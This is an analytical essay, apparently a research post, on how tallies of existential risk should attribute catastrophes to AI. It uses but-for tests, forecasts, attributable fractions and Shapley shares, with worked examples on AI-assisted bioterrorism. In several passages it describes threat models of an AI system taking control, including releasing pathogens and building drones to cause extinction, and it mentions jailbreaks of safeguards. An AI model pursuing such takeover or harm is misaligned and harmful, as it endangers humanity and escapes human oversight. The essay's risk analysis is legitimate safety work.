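These rules treat both fires as causes. That works in court, where two defendants can split the damages for one house, but a tally would count one catastrophe in two rows. The double counting hardly matters for separate disasters, which would rarely coincide. On Ord's figures, the chance that an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war would each cause an existential catastrophe in the same month is about 1 in 36 million (1/30 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,200), if the two are independent and each is as likely in one month of the century as in any other.

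Overdetermination by information is much more likely. Suppose an AI system and a scientific paper both give attackers the same instructions for making a weapon, and either source would have been enough. Wright's rule counts both as causes, but removing only the AI system would not have prevented the attack. Here too, the but-for test is the better guide to what a restriction on AI could achieve, although removing both the system and the paper would have prevented the attack.

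### How much AI has to do

In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, users of the forecasting site assume a global catastrophe has happened and estimate the probability of each possible cause. Hadshar's summary of Metaculus forecasts describes such a catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of people. One question is whether the catastrophe will be due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode", and others are about biotechnology and "other risks".

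Read literally, "failure-mode" classifies AI-designed pathogens by whether the AI system failed. If a system designs and releases a pathogen in pursuit of its own aims, it has failed, and the catastrophe belongs under AI, though biotechnology would fit as well. If an obedient system designs a pathogen at attackers' request, the system has not failed, so the catastrophe belongs under biotechnology. A model trained by its developer to refuse such requests falls in between, because its safeguards failed even though it did what the attackers wanted. A wholly new weapon from an obedient system would belong under "other risks" unless it was biological. Most of cases B to E therefore fall outside the AI category under this wording, whether or not AI was necessary.

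In a copy of the AI question dated 21 June 2026, 468 forecasters gave 25%. The figure was 27% in October 2025, when it appeared beside a question by the user lbiii (2024), *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, to which forecasters gave 2%. The latest figure for "other risks" is 20.6%, which Metaculus showed on 30 December 2024. That is high for a leftover category, but it came from only 30 forecasters, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on it.

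Prediction markets on smaller disasters can have stricter rules. The creator of Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* excludes disasters in which people just use AI as a tool "(like Photoshop)" and includes campaigns that AI largely leads. A 2025 clarification, which the site labels as an AI summary of the creator's comment, excludes AI that is only a research assistant. In a tally, this rule would exclude nearly every AI-discovered hazard, since AI would contribute to one by helping with research, though the rule might be reasonable for settling a bet.

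Another Manifold market concerns deaths that people blame on AI. It excludes diffuse, long-term effects unless an investigation clearly ties a countable number of deaths mainly to one system. But according to a similar AI summary, 1,000 deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars would count even if the cars were safer than human drivers. Under the but-for test, the fleet as a whole would not count, because more people would have died without it. Similarly, if AI finds a new weapon and also the defence against it, whoever compiles a tally has to decide whether the AI row shows the harm alone or the harm minus the protection.

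The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano counts what happens within a set period instead of testing whether AI caused each catastrophe. Techopedia reports that he gives a 46% probability that humanity will irreversibly mess up its future within a decade of building powerful AI. He divides this into 22% for an AI takeover, 9% for additional extinction risk, and 15% for "messing it up in some other way" while technology is accelerating. A takeover accounts for less than half of the total. The rest can include cases C and D without an estimate of when human scientists would have caught up. But the total would also include a disaster in that decade that had nothing to do with AI.

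### What the tournament's forecasters expected

The table below gives the XPT's median forecasts for 2100. A "catastrophe" kills more than 10% of people within five years. The experts in the AI rows specialize in AI, whereas those in the totals come from all the tournament's fields.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from all causes | 1% | 6% |
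| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from all causes | 9% | 20% |

AI makes up about a quarter of the superforecasters' total for catastrophe, close to Metaculus's 25%, though a share calculated from medians is only approximate. Hadshar reports that forecasters named bioweapons, nuclear weapons and novel technologies among the ways AI could cause such events, so they evidently didn't treat AI and biology as mutually exclusive categories. Any overlap between AI and engineered pathogens can't be large in the superforecasters' extinction figures, because they gave those pathogens only a 0.01% chance of causing extinction.

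The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 short-term questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and both groups beat educated members of the public. Both also underestimated AI progress, which is some reason to think their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too low, since sceptics often argued that powerful AI would come late or not at all.

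In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that, by 2070, cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high when both groups assumed the same progress, so underestimating AI progress explains only part of the disagreement.

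*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median expert put the chance of an "AI-related" catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. "AI-related" sounds broader than "caused by AI" and could easily include case E. The wording may matter a great deal. According to a comment under the tournament's announcement, the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. It would be worth testing whether replacing "cause" with "a proximate cause" also changes the answers.

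Argument alone is unlikely to settle the disagreement. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that both sides' views changed little over four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

### What a usable test must specify

Under the nuclear question's rules, a panel of experts decides any disputed case. After an extinction there would be no panel to settle disputes, so the purpose of a causal test in a tally is to make sure that people who give different probabilities are estimating the same thing.

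A workable test for a tally that covers a century might be that AI caused an existential catastrophe if humanity would probably have avoided it for the rest of the century had AI stayed as it was when the author made the tally.

- **The comparison** is with a world where AI stops improving, because nobody can say what the century would look like if AI had never existed. It applies to AI as a whole, so a rival company's new model doesn't count as a backup.
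- **The window** is the rest of the tally's period. Case E passes if nobody else would have found the hazard in time, and case D fails if people would have met the same disaster five years later.
- **The degree of involvement** is "probably", which is weaker than the XPT's "extremely unlikely". Suppose attackers would have had a 30% chance of succeeding without AI. By the XPT's standard AI did not cause the catastrophe, since 30% is not extremely unlikely. By the weaker standard it did.

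It seems better for a tally to count AI as the cause if the catastrophe probably would not have happened without it, because AI that raises the chance of success from 30% to near certainty is worth an official's attention. Yet this cut-off, like any other, gives opposite verdicts on nearly identical cases, such as a 49% and a 51% chance of success without AI. An author who can estimate these chances should publish them along with the verdict.

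## Measuring AI's share of a risk

Any cut-off between "caused by AI" and "not caused by AI" separates attacks to which AI contributes almost equally. Suppose AI makes two attacks certain to succeed, when one had a 49% chance without it and the other had a 51% chance. AI adds 51 percentage points to the first and 49 to the second, so a cut-off at 50 points would count only the first as caused by AI. Most AI-discovered hazards will probably be only partly due to AI, because using a discovery also takes materials, skill and time. For these hazards, it makes more sense to estimate how much of the risk comes from AI.

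### Ord's risk factors

Health statisticians can count deaths by disease, but they can also ask how many people would die if nobody smoked. Smoking causes several diseases, so the deaths it causes are spread across several categories in the first count. Ord asks the same kind of question about existential risk. He calls something a risk factor if it raises the probability of existential catastrophe without being the catastrophe itself.

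His main example is war between great powers. He asked Wiblin and colleagues to imagine a button that rules out such a war for the next hundred years, and to compare the total existential risk with and without pressing it. He guesses that the button would remove about a tenth of the total, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of the 1 in 6 total is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points.

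The comparison starts from today's world, where a great-power war may or may not happen, so the 1.7 points combine the chance of a war with the harm it would do. They use the same units as the rows of a tally, so an author can compare them directly. On Ord's figures, great-power war adds far more risk than all natural hazards together and about half as much as engineered pandemics.

The same hazard can be both a row in a tally and a risk factor for other rows. Ord gives climate change a row of 1 in 1,000, and guesses that as a factor it adds between 0.1% and 1%, largely by using up governments' capacity to deal with other problems. AI similarly has its own row and can raise the risk in the others.

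Pressing a button for AI would freeze it as it was when the author made the tally. That would remove the risk of a takeover by some future system and AI's contribution to pandemics, but also any protection that better AI would have given, such as faster vaccines. Ord's method therefore measures AI's net effect. If AI prevented more pandemics than it helped to cause, it would be what Ord calls a security factor for the pandemic row.

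Ord is sceptical of stories in which two unlikely disasters combine, because two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance will both happen only 1 time in 10,000. He suspects that the most serious risk factors work by raising the largest risks a little. By his estimates, a factor that raised the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth would add more than a percentage point to total existential risk, whereas one that made natural pandemics ten times as likely to end in catastrophe would add less than a tenth of a point. This is a good reason to look for AI's contribution in engineered pandemics first.

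Ord also considers the concept dangerous. Almost everything affects existential risk somehow, so people could relabel whatever they already wanted to work on as a risk factor. Putting a number on each factor helps to prevent this, though his own numbers are rough guesses.

### How AI could raise other risks

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply Ord's concept to AI that already exists or that developers have a clear path to building. They argue that such systems can raise existential risk without being anywhere near as intelligent as humanity, and they go through the sources of risk in turn:

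| Source of risk | How near-term AI could raise it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | An AI arms race between nuclear states; cyberattacks on a rival's secrets |
| Pandemics | False information that weakens vaccination and quarantine; help for people who want to make pathogens; rivalry that pushes states towards bioweapons |
| Climate change | False information that delays action; the energy that AI systems consume; help in finding oil and gas |
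| Natural hazards | Only general effects, such as distracted governments |
| Unaligned AI | A race in which developers cut corners on safety |
| Lasting repressive regimes | Automated surveillance |

Of the effects Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe, only AI's help with pathogens clearly involves making dangerous knowledge easier to find or use, and they admit that this part is speculative. AI's total effect as a risk factor therefore includes more than the risk from hazards it helps to discover. To measure the risk from those discoveries alone, an author would have to imagine a world where AI still runs social media and surveillance cameras but no longer helps with research.

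Their list also leaves out unforeseen risks, which they mention only when summarising Ord's categories. Nobody can describe how AI would lead to a hazard that hasn't been identified yet, so a risk-by-risk analysis will tend to miss case C, where AI finds a new kind of hazard.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw the causal links as a diagram and count how many risks each effect of AI is linked to. Relations between states affect five of the six sources of risk, while relations between states and their citizens affect only one. They rightly call conclusions from such counts speculative. In a count, the link from training AI models to climate change, for which they cite 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide from a single language model, has the same weight as the link from an arms race to nuclear war. They also give no probabilities and deliberately say little about AI's benefits, so their analysis can't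 show AI's net effect.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish AI systems that pursue the wrong aims on their own from cases where AI contributes less directly, through harmful human use, organisational failures, or competition that leads to unsafe deployment. Human misuse, they write, "may begin with a system working exactly as intended", and it can do severe harm even if the system has little autonomy. Most cases in which people use an AI-discovered hazard would be of this less direct kind.

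Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate a probability or to combine the mechanisms in one equation. They argue that each step from the first failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence, which is a good reason to be wary of a single figure for AI's share. AI might account for most of the risk of a local outbreak but much less of the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, so any figure needs to be tied to a specific outcome.

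### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists have a standard way to turn Ord's comparison into a share. The attributable fraction is the part of a risk that would vanish if one factor were absent. If P1 is the risk with the factor and P0 the risk without it, then:

attributable fraction = (P1 − P0)/P1

Ord guesses that great-power war's share of existential risk is 10%. In the earlier example, where AI finds a hazard in 2035 instead of 2040, the risk by 2100 is 6.30% with AI and 5.83% without it. AI's share is the difference divided by the risk with AI, or about 7.5%.

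The fraction is a graded version of the but-for test. If AI never prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the fraction is the probability that a given catastrophe would not have happened without AI. Two risks with fractions of 51% and 49% then get similar results, as they should.

AI can account for a large share of a risk that is still small. If AI raises a risk from 0.001% to 0.01%, its share is 90%, but it has added only 0.009 percentage points. An author should report the added points as well as the share.

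### AI's share of epidemic risk

The best-developed estimates concern large epidemics. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They also asked how the risk would change if AI reached certain capabilities by early 2026.

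The median expert's baseline was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about solving problems in laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The experts' medians imply that AI's share is:

(1.5 − 0.3)/1.5 = 80%

This is only a rough figure. The experts' 0.3% forecast already includes some chance that AI would have the capability. Their forecast for a world where AI definitely lacked it should be lower, which would push the fraction above 80%. On the other hand, an AI system that passes a virology test is probably good at many other things, and the experts may have included the effects of those too. Several other capabilities raised the forecast by a similar amount, but adding those increases together would be a mistake.

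Williams and colleagues also asked experts how safeguards would change the risk. The median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Under the formula, AI's share is 76% without the safeguards and 25% with them, for the same AI capability. The 25% is probably too low, because screening would also stop people who don't use AI. The baseline should be the risk with screening but without the AI capability, which might well be below 0.3%.

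AI's share of a risk depends on what everybody else does, so an author who quotes it should say which safeguards they are assuming.

### From a capability test to added risk

A single forecast gives readers no way to see which assumption drives the answer. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, breaks the estimate into parts. He considers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and estimates six quantities:

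- the number of people with a given level of education;
- the percentage who could synthesise a virus in a laboratory;
- the percentage whom somebody would still catch or stop;
- the percentage who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti then links these to two tests of AI. AI crosses the first threshold if, in a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. It crosses the second if a panel of experts judges that it helps to produce satisfactory plans for an attack. If AI crosses both thresholds and nobody adds safeguards, he estimates that the number of people able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and that the annual probability of an epidemic rises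 about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The probability rises less than the number of people because most of those who gain the ability have no doctorate in laboratory biology, and he assumes that they are less likely to try.

AI's share is 85% on these figures. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report, and their median estimates of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it imply a share of 83%. Both shares are close to the 80% from Williams and colleagues, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Righetti is an author of both studies and the reviewers had his model in front of them when they made their estimates. The probabilities are also very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, and his range for the risk without it reaches 1.4%, which is above his central estimate with AI.

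In the part of his work closest to AI-discovered hazards, Righetti considers AI that helps people identify viruses capable of causing an epidemic, either by discovering new information or by spreading sensitive information that already exists. Expected deaths are 2,000 a year at baseline, 14,000 if AI helps with laboratory work and planning, and 50,000 if it also helps with finding the virus. Help with finding the virus therefore adds 36,000 expected deaths a year, three times the 12,000 added by help with laboratory work and planning. But this figure assumes that AI has already made viruses easier to build. It would presumably be much lower if few people could build the viruses that AI helped to find.

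### How much the evidence can bear

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of research on language models and biological design tools, describes existing studies as at an early stage and often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. Righetti, whose later report cites the review, argues that people will probably have to make decisions about AI without certainty, and that a model can at least show where experts disagree. Both points are true, but estimating six uncertain quantities in a model still requires observations.

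In 2025 the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues published in 2026. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the design. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from the summer of 2025, including some models without their biosecurity safeguards.

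Of the novices with language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, four people with language models completed the tasks and five without. A result based on so few people can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, but it is strong evidence against a large one. The median forecaster had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without, and virologists' predictions were even less accurate.

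According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the earlier study, OpenAI's o3 model had already matched top virologists by April 2025 on the test that experts linked to a fivefold rise in risk. Yet models of about the same date did not measurably help novices in the laboratory. For biology tasks on a computer, however, Scale Labs reports that novices with language models did better than those with only the internet, and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. Written tests seem to overstate how much AI helps with manual work.

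This supports Righetti's decision to define his laboratory threshold by a trial with real people. The Active Site trial does not settle whether AI has crossed that threshold, because the threshold concerns science graduates and the whole synthesis of an influenza-like virus. The trial also used models that are now more than a year old.

The trial moved forecasts only a little. Among the 65 people who answered both before and after the results, the median risk for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The question differed slightly from the earlier study's because it also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage. Parry and colleagues then asked about a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median risk was 0.7% if a quarter of the novices with AI succeeded and only 5% of the others did, compared with 0.3% if AI again made no large difference. This implies that AI would account for about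 57% of the risk if it made novices five times as likely to succeed.

The forecasters' starting estimate of 0.3% is surprisingly low. AI had passed the virology test before they answered, so the earlier experts' conditional forecast would suggest something near 1.5%. The two groups were different people answering slightly different questions, but conditional forecasts may well exaggerate, because people can expect a new capability to alarm them and then not be alarmed when it arrives.

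The evidence is too weak to support a figure as precise as 80%. For complete novices using mid-2025 models, AI's share could be close to zero. If later models do help people with laboratory work, forecasters expect AI's share to exceed half. All these estimates concern epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, about 1 in 80,000 of the world's population, or do comparable economic damage. An author shouldn't copy these shares into the engineered-pandemics row of an existential tally, because the attackers, pathogens and safeguards that matter could all be different.

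### Why shares can add up to more than 100%

AI is rarely the only factor that somebody could remove. Suppose there are just two, AI and lax screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, and that the annual risk of some catastrophe is as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Strict screening | Lax screening |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| With AI | 0.5% | 1.5% |

In the world with both factors, removing AI would cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%, so AI's attributable fraction is 1.1/1.5, or 73%. Tightening the screening would cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.5%, so the fraction for lax screening is 1.0/1.5, or 67%. The two fractions add up to 140%.

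Both calculations are correct. AI alone adds 0.3 percentage points to the 0.2% background risk, and lax screening alone adds 0.2. Together they add 1.3, so 0.8 points arise only when both are present. Removing either factor removes those 0.8 points, so both fractions include them. Ord makes the same point about his imaginary buttons. If someone has already pressed one, the next will remove less risk than it would have alone.

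In the extreme case, a catastrophe needs every link in a chain of events. Sienicki and Sienicki describe chains in which a dangerous process has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and recovery has to fail. If the catastrophe can't happen any other way, breaking any one link removes the whole risk, so each link has an attributable fraction of 100%.

AI systems can also interact with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that general-purpose AI agents and specialised biological tools may together create greater risks than either creates alone. Calculating a fraction of the risk for each and adding the two would count the joint risk twice.

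The fractions can also add up to far too little. When attackers can get the same instructions from either an AI system or a published paper, removing only one does not change the risk, so each has a fraction of zero even though the instructions made the attack possible.

### Shapley shares

A tally's rows have to add up to the right total, so an author who wants to divide a joint risk between two rows needs a different measure. One option is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains from cooperation among a group of players. Here the players are the risk factors. The author imagines adding them to the world one at a time, notes how much each increases the risk, and averages each factor's increases over every possible order.

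With two factors there are only two orders. If AI arrives first, it raises the risk from 0.2% to 0.5%, and lax screening then raises it to 1.5%. If lax screening arrives first, it raises the risk from 0.2% to 0.4%, and AI does the rest:

| Order of arrival | AI adds | Lax screening adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| Lax screening first | 1.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |

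The shares sum to 1.3 percentage points, the total risk that the two factors add. The remaining 0.2% would exist without either factor, so it is assigned to neither. The method also works for the attackers who have two sources for the same instructions. It would assign half of the added risk to the AI system and half to the paper, instead of none to either.

Shapley shares depend on how finely the author divides the factors. Suppose that "AI" in the example consists of agents and biological tools, and that neither has any effect without the other. If the author treats them as two factors, lax screening gets 0.47 points instead of 0.6, and the two kinds of AI together get 0.83 instead of 0.7. AI's share grows only because it is counted as two factors, since the risk itself hasn't changed. The choice of factors is therefore as much a matter of judgement as the choice of rows.

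The method also requires a probability for every combination of factors, which means four probabilities for two factors, as in the first table, and 1,024 for ten. Forecasters who struggle to estimate the risk in the actual world are unlikely to give sensible estimates for a thousand hypothetical worlds. In practice, an author could use Shapley shares for only a few factors at a time.

The attributable fraction is usually more useful than the Shapley share to an official deciding what to do. An official who can tighten DNA screening but has no power over AI would remove 1.0 points of risk by tightening it, not the 0.6 in the Shapley share. If a colleague had already removed AI's contribution, tighter screening would remove only 0.2 points. The Shapley share is the average of these two figures. It also leaves out what the measure would cost and whether anybody could enforce it.

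## Double-counting, gaps and how to avoid them

Shapley shares can divide a joint risk between two rows, but only once the author has noticed that the rows share it. The formula for two overlapping rows is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose that, out of 100 commuters, 50 own a car, 30 own a bicycle and 20 own both. Adding 50 and 30 counts those 20 people twice, so the number who own at least one of the two is 50 + 30 − 20 = 60.

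Ord gives 10% to unaligned AI and 3.3% to engineered pandemics. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 10% of 3.3%, or 0.33%. The chance of at least one is then 13.0%, slightly less than the 13.3% from adding the two estimates.

For Ord's whole table, it is easier to start with the chance of avoiding every catastrophe. If the rows are independent, this is the product of the chances of avoiding each one. The last number below covers the seven small rows together:

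0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.997 = 0.822

That leaves a 17.8% chance of at least one catastrophe. The rows add up to 19.0%, and Ord gives a total of 1 in 6, or 16.7%.

### Why the rows exceed the total

Double-counting is the mistake of entering the same scenario twice, which gives one possible event two probabilities and can make the rows add up to more than the total. For example, an AI system that takes control by releasing a pathogen might appear under both AI and pandemics.

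The rows can add up to more than the total without any mistake, because two different catastrophes could happen in the same century. If the risks are independent, accounting for this overlap lowers the total from 19.0% to 17.8%. Rounding can explain the remaining gap to Ord's 1 in 6, since 17.8% is about 1 in 5.6, whereas 19.0% would round to 1 in 5.

Ord's total doesn't show whether he counted anything twice. Any figure from about 15.4% to 18.2% rounds to 1 in 6, so an overlap of a couple of percentage points could go unnoticed.

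The risks are probably not independent. Suppose the coming century is equally likely to be careful or careless. In a careful century the risk is 2% from AI and 0.67% from engineered pandemics, and in a careless one it is 18% and 6%. The averages are still Ord's 10% and 3.3%, but the chance of both rises from 0.33% to 0.55% because the two risks tend to be high together. This effect is small compared with the uncertainty in each row's estimate.

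Humanity can lose its potential only once, so it is difficult to make sense of two existential catastrophes in the same future. If AI takes over in 2070, a pandemic in 2090 has no potential left to destroy. An author can deal with this by defining each row as the chance that its catastrophe comes first. The rows then exclude one another and must add up to the total. The drawback is that each row depends on all the others. If the risk from AI goes up, the pandemic row goes down a little, even though pathogens are no safer.

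### Risks that fall between the rows

A table can also leave a risk out, and this error is harder to notice. Ord's estimate for AI covers only loss of control. If he based his pandemic estimate on what people could do without AI, then neither row includes a pathogen that an obedient AI system designs for a cult. If the risk from such pathogens were 1%, the total would be about one percentage point too low, and nobody could discover this by checking the addition.

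This is one form of Aird's worry about what the 1 in 10 estimate leaves out. Ord's 2024 talk suggests that he might count such pathogens under pandemics, but his pandemic estimate dates from 2020, before chatbots gave most people a reason to think about where to count them.

The same table can double-count some scenarios and omit others. An AI system that takes control with a pathogen might be in both rows, while a cult that uses an obedient AI system is in neither. The errors would then partly cancel out, and the total could be about right even though both rows are wrong. A reader who only wants to know how worried to be might not mind, but somebody deciding between AI safety and biosecurity needs each row to be right.

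### How much of the AI risk runs through biology

The size of any double-counting depends on how many AI catastrophes would also be pandemics. Metaculus's Ragnarök questions about the cause of a global catastrophe allow a rough estimate. If every catastrophe had exactly one cause, the answers should add up to 100%. At one point they added up to 132%, with 27% for biotechnology. If the extra 32 points are overlap, and if half of the biotechnology risk also belongs under AI, then about 14 points, nearly half of the AI risk, count towards both.

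This seems too high for existential catastrophes. In the near term, few groups have the skill to make a pathogen much worse than anything in nature, and AI that speeds up their work would also speed up work on vaccines and detection. An AI system capable of taking over the world would have many ways to do it. But it is hard to name a better method of killing almost everybody than releasing a pathogen and then attacking the survivors.

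People who disagree about how much the AI and pathogen rows overlap may be answering different questions. One is how often an AI catastrophe would involve a pathogen, which determines how much a tally could double-count. Another is how much safer humanity would be if pathogens were unavailable. A hostile AI system might use a pathogen in most of its successful plans and still be almost as dangerous without one, because it could switch to another plan. The overlap could therefore be large even if biosecurity does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

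At most 3.3 points of Ord's 10% for AI could also be in his pandemic row, since that row totals only 3.3 points. The true overlap is probably well below that, because some of the pandemic risk has nothing to do with AI, and an AI system can take control without killing anybody.

### Tracing the pathways

An author can find overlaps and gaps by writing out how each catastrophe would happen, step by step. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, does this for six kinds of risk from AI. Each pathway starts with a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, which leads to an event and then to a consequence. Three of them are:

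| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | An AI model with relevant abilities | Somebody releases a dangerous agent | Mass injury and death |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI system | The system creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general abilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose their autonomy |

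Bioweapons appear in both the weapons pathway and the sudden loss of control, so a tally with separate rows for bioweapons and loss of control could count the same attack twice. One of the seven dimensions Chin uses to describe each risk, the "entity", could help separate them. The entity is human in the weapons pathway and AI in the sudden loss of control, so an author could assign a bioweapon attack according to who decided to carry it out. This works unless people and an AI system decide together, and Chin accepts that there is a wide spectrum between the two.

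Pathways are just as useful for finding gaps. Writing down the steps of case E, in which people use AI's published discovery years later, makes it obvious that a row for "attacks with AI's help" might leave that case out.

In case C, where AI finds a kind of hazard that nobody had named, a pathway model has no known steps to draw between the discovery and the disaster. In September 2025, Chin knew of no credible claims that AI models were suggesting unknown routes to bioweapons, so the weapons pathway covers only AI's help with steps that people already understand. Chin also describes just one scenario for each risk and assigns no probabilities, and a model of this kind can show that two rows overlap but not by how much.

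### How naming a risk changes its probability

Filling a gap with a new row called "AI-discovered hazards" might make the total too high even if the row overlaps with no others, because people tend to judge a possibility more likely once somebody has named it.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this tendency in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A person judges a description by its support, roughly how much evidence for it comes to mind. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for the alternative, then the judged probability of A is:

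s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Now let A be "death from natural causes", and split it into A1, "death from heart disease", and A2, "death from some other natural cause". Logically nothing has changed. But according to the theory, in the form that Eva and Brooks (1999), in *Generating Support*, present it:

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

Naming heart disease either raises the support for natural causes or leaves it unchanged. Asking about heart disease and other natural causes separately, then adding the answers, can raise it further.

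Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. They gave the doctors a description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same choices plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew that she had only one condition and that their answers had to add up to 100%.

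Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Those with the long list gave the same set of possibilities 69%, and they gave gastroenteritis an average of 16%, compared with 31% from doctors with the short list. Appendicitis is an obvious possibility when somebody has abdominal pain, yet even trained doctors seem to have given it too little weight when it wasn't on the list.

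Ord's unforeseen row is also a "none of the above" category, so support theory implies that people will tend to underestimate it. If splitting Ord's allowance had the same proportional effect as splitting the doctors' category, 3.3% would become 4.6%. There is no reason to expect exactly that effect, but a change of about one percentage point would matter in a table where the entry for nuclear war is 0.1%.

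Whether the higher figure would be better is another question. A new name can remind people of something they had overlooked, which is a genuine improvement, or it can just draw their attention. A second experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues shows how far attention alone can go. They described a man of 67 who had just had a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, and asked each of them about only one possible outcome:

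| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| He dies in hospital | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| He lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Sum | 164% |

The four outcomes can't overlap, and the physicians knew their colleagues were judging the others. Each group also overestimated its outcome compared with the frequencies in the medical literature. The Metaculus questions are similar, since different people answer separate questions about each cause. Forecasters could have produced a sum of 132% even if they believed there was no overlap between AI and biology, so the estimate of 14 shared points is very weak.

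Psychologists still disagree about the explanation. Eva and Brooks suggest that people form a general impression of how large a category is and reasonably give larger categories a higher probability. In an experiment they describe, students lowered their estimate for one diagnosis when they saw more alternatives, even ones that experts considered implausible. By analogy, a few far-fetched examples of what AI might discover could change the estimates in the other rows.

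Some evidence also goes against the theory. It implies that the judged probabilities of two exclusive and exhaustive options will add up to 100%, and Redelmeier and colleagues found a sum of 99% when medical students judged a patient's chances of leaving hospital alive or dying there. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which such pairs sometimes added up to more than 100% and sometimes less. A new row will probably inflate a tally, but the correction for this should not be a fixed amount.

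Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to split up broad categories and compare possibilities that are equally specific. It also makes sense to estimate a tally's total first and then divide it among the rows. This keeps the length of the list from affecting the total, but not from affecting how it is divided. The Stanford doctors had a fixed 100% to divide, and they still divided it differently when given the longer list.

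### A grid of origins and means

The most thorough way to avoid both double-counting and gaps is to classify every catastrophe by origin and by means at the same time. Each combination gets its own cell, and the figure in a cell is the chance that a catastrophe of that kind comes first. The numbers below are invented:

| Origin | Engineered pathogens | Other named means | Means nobody has named | Total |
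|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system takes control | 1% | 8% | 1% | 10% |
| People use a discovery that needed AI | 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| AI is not needed | 2% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Total | 4% | 11.5% | 3.5% | 19% |

The first two rows add up to a 13% chance of a catastrophe that involves AI, and the first column adds up to a 4% chance of one that involves an engineered pathogen. The two cells included in both sums total 2 points, so the chance of a catastrophe that involves AI, an engineered pathogen or both is 13 + 4 − 2 = 15%.

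Case B, in which people use AI to design a pathogen, goes in the second row, in the column for pathogens. Case C goes in the same row, in the column for means nobody has named. Case E also goes in that row, however many years pass before the attack. Its column depends on whether the hazard had a name when the author made the grid.

A later edition can give a newly named hazard its own column, marked "not named in 2020". The mark records that the hazard was a surprise, so readers can check the old allowance against it.

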